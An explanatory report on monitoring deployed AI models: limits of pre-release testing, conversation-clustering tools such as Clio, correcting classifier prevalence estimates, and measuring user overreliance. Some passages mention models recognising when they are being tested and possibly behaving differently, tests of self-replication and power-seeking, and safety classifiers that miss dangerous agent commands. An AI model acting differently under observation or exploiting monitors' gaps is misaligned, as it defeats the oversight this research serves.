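# Monitoring deployed AI models for overreliance, emergent behaviour and economic effects

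## What monitoring after release means and what it can observe

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, or of its effects, after the system has gone into real use. Most of the systems in question are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and produce text of their own, and the chatbots and agents that companies build on them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers test these models before release, often with outside experts, but the public then uses them in ways the testers never tried. Developers, regulators and independent researchers use monitoring to learn what happens. Other industries have long monitored their products after release. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows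 the effects of medicines on whole populations.

Three problems call for monitoring after release: users can trust or depend on a model too much, a model can behave in ways that its developer neither intended nor found in testing, and widespread use can change employment and output. All three are among the twelve areas of risk listed in the *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in March 2023 to describe the risks of its newest model and the tests it had run. The card calls them overreliance, "risky emergent behaviors" and economic impacts. OpenAI used "overreliance" to mean excessive trust and dependence, which can lead users to miss mistakes, supervise the model too little or lose skills of their own. It used "emergent" to describe new abilities that come with more powerful models, above all long-term planning and the pursuit of power and resources. In monitoring,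 emergent behaviour has a wider sense and covers any behaviour that the developer neither intended nor found before release, including mundane faults. The economic impacts included displacement of workers, lower wages and greater inequality, alongside possible gains in productivity and job satisfaction.

OpenAI could not settle questions about overreliance, emergent behaviour or economic effects before it released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it could not. But the group tested earlier versions, and the released version was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. The more than fifty experts who probed the model came mostly from universities and industry, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI also expected that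 users might pay less attention to the model's warnings as they grew used to it, a habit that takes months to form and that nobody can observe by testing an unreleased model. It promised to keep monitoring economic effects through experiments on workers, surveys of users and firms, and a programme of access for researchers.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Real users behave differently from test users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since superseded), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given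 the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group.

Transcripts help to explain the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often did not include it in their final answer. A developer would not have learned of this from exam questions or simulated patients, because scores on the exam questions were largely uncorrelated with the results from people, and scores with simulated patients were only weakly correlated with them.

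Developers increasingly use one language model to play the customer while they test another. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave their details all at once and seldom pushed back when the agent made an error, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. They also rated the agent more generously. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which included participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users overstated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on hard ones. They were least accurate at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

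A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so a clean test covers only a sample of its possible answers and can't guarantee the rest. If a fault appears once in 100,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a service that sends ten million replies a day will produce it about 100 times. Small differences in wording add to the variation. In the medical study, two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar messages, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

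Some models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a collection of transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary deployment. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, and leave open whether they behave differently as a result. Evaluators already treat that possibility as serious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

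Better tests can narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the last reply from recent conversations with an existing model and has the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI then counts undesired behaviours in the new replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and some were off by much more. The replayed conversations also contain few of the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

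This method is probably the best case for replacing monitoring with testing, but it doesn't quite succeed. It needs conversations from an earlier deployment, and OpenAI could determine how accurate it was only by measuring again after release. It cannot be expected to detect behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. People may also use a more capable model in ways that past conversations don't reflect. And because the method replaces a single reply, it doesn't show what the user would have done next.

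### Watching a system and watching its effects

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define the post-deployment period as starting once a system is in at least partial working operation, and they count any type of measurement, continuous or not, as monitoring. They held three workshops, reviewed 87 papers and sorted their findings into six categories.

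| Category | Question | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correct answers to check against are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Monitors know little about who the users are or what they intend |
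| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | A model may act differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Good measures of benefit to people do not yet exist |

Overreliance falls under human factors, a category that took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published literature. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors. Unexpected behaviour falls partly under functionality and partly under security.

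Economic effects fit the six categories less well. The sixth sounds as if it should include them, but the survey covers only the AI system and the components that interact directly with it. It leaves out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models because including them would have made the subject too large. That is reasonable, but it means a company could satisfy all six categories, with excellent records of what its chatbot wrote and how often it failed, and still not know whether its customers were hiring fewer trainees. Monitoring a system and monitoring its effects on society require different data, mostly held by different people.

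### Where the evidence comes from

Stein and Dunlop divide the relevant information into three kinds: which organisations use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harms or wider effects follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses much the same division. No single party has all three. A cloud company that hosts a model may know which firms have bought access, the firm that runs an application sees the conversations, and users know what they did afterwards. People affected indirectly, such as job applicants screened out by an AI system, may not know that AI was involved.

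Conversation logs are the richest source of data on chatbots, and the company that runs the application holds them. They record what the user typed and what the model replied, but seldom show who the user was, why they asked, or whether they took the advice. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from the creators of Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to summarise conversations in bulk, that analysts cannot establish users' intentions for certain or observe the full effects on society from chat data. Companies also rely on automatic classifiers to calculate rates across millions of conversations, and these classifiers make errors. Logs also have gaps. OpenAI's replay study analysed only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may leave no central log.

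The same companies hold user ratings, such as a thumbs-up under a reply. These are easy to collect, but few people give them. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Ratings are especially poor at detecting overreliance, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to mark it down.

For agents, the important record is the log of actions, such as files opened, commands run and messages sent. The developer or the business that deploys the agent may hold this log, and often each holds part of it. The log can show that an agent deleted a file but may not show whether anyone needed it, and it omits actions outside the monitored channels. More detailed logging would help, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a conflict between full traceability, which requires keeping a lot of data, and privacy,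 which favours keeping little.

Surveys can cover things that usage logs do not record, such as whether people feel lonelier or whether a firm has cut jobs. Their accuracy depends on respondents' memory and honesty, and on them knowing that they used AI. A single survey also cannot separate cause from selection. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than others, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have sought it out.

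Experiments can separate the two because the researcher randomly assigns who uses the system. University researchers run many of these experiments, and developers run some. They are limited in scale, realism and speed. The participants in the medical study were not ill, and by the time Bean and colleagues published in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones they tested. An experiment that lasts an hour or two also cannot detect the gradual loss of a skill over a year.

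Incident reports describe individual failures and are usually kept in public databases or a company's own files. They can reveal that a failure is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how many uses went well. Workshop participants told NIST that current efforts depend heavily on news coverage. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may produce no recognisable incident.

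National statistical offices produce the official figures on employment, wages and output. These figures matter most for claims about the economy, and they cover people who have never used a chatbot. They rarely identify which workers used which AI system, or for what, so linking them to AI requires other data. Stein and Dunlop mention, as a possible model, the anonymised payment data that credit card companies supply to the UK's Office for National Statistics. When they wrote, in 2024, no government had comparable powers to obtain data on AI use.

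The obvious remedy is to combine these sources. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, urge governments to do so, arguing that only combined data can causally link AI use to its effects. In practice, the sources remain separate. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats tracking users through to health outcomes as a long-term ideal and names data silos between organisations as an obstacle. For instance, a developer may hold the conversation while a hospital holds the diagnosis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists turning usage data into meaningful insight about impacts as an unsolved problem. Weak incentives to share information add to the difficulty.

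### Proxies, outcomes and the strength of a claim

Because outcomes are hard to observe, most monitoring relies on proxy measures, which are easy to record and stand in for the outcome of interest. For the person with the bleed on the brain, a thumbs-up on the chatbot's reply is a proxy measure, while whether she reached a hospital in time is an outcome measure. A frightened person may well find advice to rest in a dark room helpful and give it a thumbs-up, even if following it keeps her from reaching a hospital in time. A doctor's grade for the reply would be a better measure, but it would still be a proxy because the patient might not follow good advice.

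Proxies can also become less reliable with use. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. For example, a developer that trains its model to earn more thumbs-up ratings may make the model more agreeable without making users any healthier.

Public statements about monitoring tend not to distinguish between three increasingly strong claims. The first, "We monitor this", is only about what a company does, so it would remain true even if every figure were getting worse. To check it, an outsider needs to know what the company measures, in which products and how often.

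"The model's responses improved" is a claim about outputs, as is "harmful responses fell by 80%". Such claims require the same measure on comparable conversations before and after the change, with some account of the measure's errors. The choice of conversations matters a good deal, because a fall of 80% on difficult test prompts may not mean a fall of 80% in ordinary use. OpenAI compared its replay method with the deliberately difficult prompts that it uses for system cards. Where the frequency of a behaviour changed substantially after release, the difficult prompts were worse at predicting both the direction of the change and the new rate.

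Showing that people are better off requires measuring how they fare and comparing that with what would have happened otherwise. Better responses aren't enough evidence, because users adjust to them. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a model's false statements could become more dangerous as the model became more truthful, since users would come to trust it. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch 9 of the errors, so they act on one. The next version gets only 2 in 100 wrong, but its users have stopped checking, so they act on both errors, twice as many as before.

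## Turning conversation logs into rates

People on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). That is too many to read, so companies estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful responses by taking a sample, having a language model sort it into categories, and counting. The percentage they publish depends on how they chose the sample, how often the model sorts wrongly, and whether they count users, conversations or messages.

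### From conversations to clusters

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and includes most of the prompts.

Clio first extracts attributes, or "facets", from each conversation. A program computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user wants. Each answer is at most two sentences long and omits names and other identifying details. In one example from a public dataset, a user wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The model recorded a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses, which is close but already slightly less exact,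 since "video marketing" has become "digital marketing".

A second program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then divides the summaries into however many clusters the analyst chooses, often thousands. It assigns each summary to the nearest cluster centre, recalculates the centres and repeats. A larger model reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a short description. It also gathers the clusters into broader groups. The caption request went into a cluster about social media captions, then into a group about social media content, and then into a broader one about digital marketing.

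The percentage is then the number of conversations in a category divided by the total. In a random sample of one million Claude conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development accounted for just over 10%. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Clio protects privacy at four points. A model omits private information when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a cluster. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The auditor was a prompted model, though it had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

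### How often the sorting is right

Tamkin and colleagues checked the individual steps by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

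To test the whole process on conversations whose topics they already knew, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 of them in 15 languages, across 20 broad categories. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a second set about troubling subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed the drop to some overlap between the categories and to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations.

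These are good results for broad topics. But conversations that Claude wrote to fit a category are probably easier for Claude to sort than real conversations, in which people change the subject and leave things unsaid. An error rate of 6% would also be too high for measuring something that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, because the errors would greatly outnumber the real cases.

Anthropic has since used the method for its Economic Index, which tracks the work people bring to Claude, and has renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but received only totals and cluster descriptions.

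The results were sensitive to the wording of the questions. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a model asked about users' attitudes to running might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. The model's descriptions can also exaggerate safety problems, partly because the prompts encourage specific descriptions of harmful behaviour. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option, or to select the relevant conversations with a separate classifier first. It removed the answers to one question from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading clusters.

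### Starting with fixed categories

Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Tracking a known use over time is simpler with fixed categories defined in advance. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, took this approach with ChatGPT. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one user message from each. No researcher read the messages. An internal tool removed personal information, and a language model then assigned each message to categories, such as whether it was likely part of the user's paid work.

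The model's input also included up to ten earlier messages, because many messages make no sense alone. For example, one user wrote "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers, and the request is unclear without that earlier message.

The researchers tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Human reviewers labelled 149 messages, and the researchers compared the model's labels with the most common human label for each message. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. On whether a message was for work, the model scored 0.83, while pairs of human reviewers averaged 0.66. On the message's topic, the model scored 0.56.

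The model did much worse at judging whether the user was satisfied, with a kappa of 0.14, though agreement between people was only 0.20. When users had given a reply a thumbs-down, the model was about as likely to rate the interaction good as bad. Someone monitoring the logs can tell that a request to rewrite a complaint to the personnel department is work, but can seldom tell from the text whether the rewrite helped.

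Chatterji and colleagues also excluded from their sample users who said they were under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and deleted conversations. These exclusions may have little effect on an estimate of how many people use ChatGPT for cooking, but they could distort an estimate of emotional distress much more, since teenagers are missing and people may be especially likely to delete conversations about distress.

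### Correcting for false alarms

When a category is rare, a classifier with a low error rate can still produce a badly wrong estimate of how common it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Tamkin and colleagues found both false positives and missed cases when they used Clio to examine Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they had often missed translations of sexually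 explicit text.

Suppose that a chatbot has one million users and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, really show signs of some problem. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The numbers in this invented example come out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
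| Total | 6,343 | 993,657 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.63% of users, more than four times the true share. It classifies more than 99% of users correctly, but only 21% of the people it flags are real cases. The other users are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can work backwards to the true prevalence. The flagged users consist of real cases that the classifier caught and other people it flagged by mistake:

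flagged rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Multiplying out the brackets and moving the false-positive rate to the left gives:

flagged rate − false-positive rate = prevalence × (recall − false-positive rate)

Dividing both sides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate leaves the corrected prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

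In the example, this is (0.634% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), which is 0.15%, as it should be.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the false-positive rate is really 0.6% but the company believes it is 0.5%, the classifier will flag 0.73% of users and the corrected estimate will be 0.26%, almost three quarters too high. If the real rate is 0.4%, the estimate will be 0.04%, and if it is 0.35%, the estimate will be negative. An error in recall changes the estimate much less here. If recall is really 80% and the company believes it is 90%, the estimate will be 0.13%.

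So the company needs to know the false-positive rate very precisely. To measure a rate of about 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need to run the classifier on roughly 19,000 users known not to be cases. A few hundred test examples may be enough for a common category such as work use, but they are far too few here.

Reviewing only the flagged users takes less work. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision gives the share of all users whom the classifier flagged correctly, and dividing that share by recall gives the prevalence. If reviewers examine a random 1,000 of the flagged users and find that 21% are real cases, they know precision to within about 2.5 percentage points. If recall is 90%, the prevalence is then between about 0.13% and 0.17%. But the reviewers have to read a thousand people's most sensitive conversations. Recall is also hard to measure,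 because the 150 missed cases are scattered among almost a million unflagged users, or about one in every 6,600.

OpenAI says that it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Its announcement gives neither the precision nor the recall of its classifiers, so outsiders can't apply the correction or tell whether OpenAI already has.

### Users, conversations and messages

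Even with a perfect classifier, the rate depends on whether the company counts users, conversations or messages. For example, 1,000 people might each have ten conversations in a week, with ten messages per conversation. If two of them each have one conversation about self-harm, and three messages in each of those conversations mention it, the rate is 0.2% of users, 0.02% of conversations and 0.006% of messages. The first rate is more than thirty times the last. In OpenAI's figures for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the share of weekly users was five times the share of messages.

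A rate per user is best for estimating how many people may need help, and a rate per message is best for estimating how often the model receives a certain kind of request. If the affected users talk to the chatbot far more than others do, the rate per message can even exceed the rate per user.

The rate also depends on the period it covers. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of a problem in any given week. The share affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to almost 8%, if they are different people each week.

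Some differences in the denominator are easy to overlook. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, while an earlier Anthropic study put the figure for Claude at 33%. The Anthropic study counted only conversations that might involve a task from somebody's job. Chatterji and colleagues thought this restriction explained part of the gap and differences between the two companies' users explained another part.

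How a company samples conversations can also change the denominator. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes chose conversations at random, which gives long and short ones the same weight. At other times they chose Claude's replies at random and took the conversations containing them, so a conversation with fifty replies was more likely to enter the sample than one with two. The second method gives a higher rate for anything that happens mainly in long conversations. Chatterji and colleagues chose conversations first and then one message from each. They describe weights that adjust for the total number of messages each day but none for the length of the conversation, so messages from long conversations may count too little.

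Errors also add up differently at the message and user levels. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and a company counts a user as affected if any of their messages is flagged. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 1% chance of being wrongly counted as affected that week, compared with 0.1% for someone who sends ten. Heavy users will therefore appear to be affected more often than light users, even if they are not.

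### Trends that come from the measurement

A measured rate can rise or fall when nobody's behaviour has changed. In the earlier example, suppose engineers reduce the classifier's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.3%. The share of users it flags drops from 0.63% to 0.43%, a fall of almost a third, while the true prevalence stays at 0.15%. Somebody who saw only the flagged rates might credit a new safety feature with the drop. Changing the definition of a category, or the model that applies it, can have the same effect. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with its past ones because its tools will evolve.

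The company can guard against this by running the new classifier on the old conversations, or by running both classifiers together for a while. The first option only works if the company has kept the conversations, which may conflict with promises to delete them. Even if the company never changes the classifier, the number of false alarms per user will rise if people begin to send more messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per active user had grown in every sign-up cohort of ChatGPT users.

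New users can also change a rate. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's early users are emotionally dependent on it, compared with 0.1% of its later users. If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is 0.55%. If later users grow to four fifths of the total, the rate falls by about half, to 0.28%, even though no dependent user has become less dependent.

One way to check whether a rate changed only because new users arrived is to group users by when they joined. Chatterji and colleagues did this for the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work, which rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Newer users sent a higher share of non-work messages, but the share also rose among people who had joined earlier, and the earliest group's share stayed close to the overall share. The researchers concluded that most of the increase came from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT. This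 is fairly convincing, though the people still active in an early group may differ from those who stopped using ChatGPT.

In the same figures, work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total, even though their number more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Similarly, a company could report a falling rate of harmful conversations while the number of people harmed goes up.

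### What privacy costs

The privacy protections in these methods also make them less informative. Clio's minimum cluster size prevents a description from pointing to one person, but it also hides anything that only a few people do. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. When Chatterji and colleagues compared occupations, their data partner withheld results for any group smaller than 100 users. If the sample had included 99 anaesthetists, they would have been left out of the results or counted in a broader group of medical professionals.

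Omitting small categories from a published table with a threshold doesn't always hide them. In Anthropic's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so readers can work out that the remaining one showed high frustration. Anthropic does not regard this as a breach of privacy unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

Researchers disagree about how much protection is enough. Tamkin and colleagues relied on several imperfect layers because formal guarantees are hard to apply to free-text descriptions. One such guarantee, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from invented medical conversations in their own copy of Clio, and they argue that such layers are inadequate without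 formal guarantees. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to attack the results of its 2026 pilot. They could not identify any user, but they did connect one cluster with a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will also hide more of the uncommon uses.

Privacy rules also make mistakes harder to find. In the 2026 pilot, nobody could compare a doubtful category with the Claude conversations behind it. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

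When Anthropic investigates misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

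Clustering can detect that pattern because the conversations resemble one another. It is much less suited to detecting a pattern across one person's conversations. Somebody might ask a chatbot every evening for two months whether to leave their partner. Each conversation could contain a reasonable question and a balanced answer, so a classifier that reads them one at a time would flag none of them, because the sign of dependence is the repetition over sixty conversations.

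To detect this, a company would have to link each person's conversations over time, and a long history is much easier to trace to a person than an isolated exchange. Chatterji and colleagues had one sample organised by user, but it contained at most six messages from each person. Anthropic draws a separate random sample for every study, which is part of its argument that nobody can identify users by combining studies. It says it would have to reconsider the risk if it allowed researchers to follow the same users over time.

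## Overreliance on wrong answers and the loss of skill

In task work, overreliance is the chance that a user accepts an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is the chance that a user rejects it when it is right. To calculate either, a researcher has to know which outputs were right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a "judge" receives a suggestion from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. This set-up comes from research on human advice, but in the newer studies the advisor is an AI system.

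Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two people decide which to accept.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 92% | 92% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 0% |
| Overreliance | 80% | 60% |

A company that logged only acceptances would see no difference between them. Knowing the system's overall accuracy would help a little, because the rates are connected:

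acceptance rate = accuracy × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − accuracy) × overreliance

Acceptance logs can't measure overreliance, the share of wrong answers a user accepts, unless the company also knows which answers were correct. If a user accepts 92 of 100 answers and 80 of the 100 are right, overreliance could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. It is 60% if the user accepted every right answer and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and 100% if the user rejected eight right answers and accepted all the wrong ones. If 92 of the answers were right, the same log could come from someone who never accepted a wrong answer.

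Overreliance is different from frequent use. Somebody who asks a chatbot a hundred questions a day and checks every answer may not be overreliant on it, or emotionally reliant on it. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is one cause of overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that people also accept wrong answers by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision.

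Justified trust is hard to separate from overreliance. If a system gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and a user accepts every answer, her overreliance is 100%. But if each check takes a minute and the error takes ten minutes to repair, checking everything would take 1,000 minutes to save ten, so she is right not to check. If the one error would erase her employer's customer records, she probably should. Whether a high rate of overreliance is a problem depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

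### When the advice is wrong

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which an AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials and wrong advice in the rest. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. When the advice was presented in the plainest way tested, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With the richest presentation, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice. The richer presentation therefore reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, and participants were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

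The richer version may still have helped participants. If every override of wrong advice led to a right answer, they were right about 62% of the time with the plainest version and 67% with the richest. Accuracy rose along with overreliance because most of the advice was right. If the system had been wrong in more than about 53% of trials and people had behaved the same way, the richer version would have made them less accurate. With either version, participants would have done better by always following the system, which was right in 75% of trials.

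Doctors make both kinds of error. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of AI in diagnosis and found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The doctors evidently got little benefit from a model that outperformed them, much as participants in the British medical study often left out conditions the chatbot had mentioned. In other experiments in the review, doctors who read scans became much less accurate when the AI system's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats this evidence of harm as preliminary because it comes from single studies or designs with limitations.

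A company seldom knows which of its chatbot's answers were wrong, so it would be useful to recognise overreliance from users' behaviour alone. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The study planted plausible false information in the model's responses and measured how much of it reached each person's final answers. People who absorbed little of it tended to read the task carefully first and copy only the pieces they needed. Those who absorbed a lot often skipped the initial reading, pasted whole paragraphs and kept returning to the model's responses. These are correlations in a small group, so a developer would need to test them in its own product, on tasks with known answers, before counting pasted paragraphs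 as overreliance.

### Warnings and prompts to check

The simplest remedy is a permanent notice that the system makes mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial of the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", from which researchers concluded that such warnings fail. Even if people heeded the notice, they could reject right answers as well as wrong ones, because it appears beside both. If it led the first user in the table to reject a tenth of the answers she now accepts, her overreliance would fall from 80% to 72%, but her underreliance would rise from 5% to 14.5%.

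Marking individual answers as uncertain can work better, provided the system marks mainly wrong ones. Suppose it marks 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. A user who checks only the marked answers, and checks them well, examines 25 answers instead of 100 and accepts five of the 20 wrong ones, an overreliance of 25%. If the system marked 25 answers at random, about five of them would be wrong, and checking them would leave her overreliance at about 75%.

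Other remedies make people consider the evidence for themselves, which researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, an interface might ask for the user's answer before it shows the system's. Earlier research cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. The approach also takes users' time, and people may stop making the effort if they have to do it all day.

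Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask the user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through the session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The other 86.4% approved it, which is a strict measure of overreliance because the experimenters knew that the command was wrong.

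Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Repetition seems to make people less careful, though testers approved most of the commands even at the start. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which would tend to make them more careful.

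Anthropic published these figures to promote an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Auto mode also creates a new risk of overreliance, since users may assume that whatever the classifier allows is safe.

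### Skill without the machine

A user who accepts an AI system's good advice for long enough may lose the ability to manage without it. Evaluators can't detect this loss from conversation logs, because the user's work may look as good as ever while the system is available. They have to test the user without the system.

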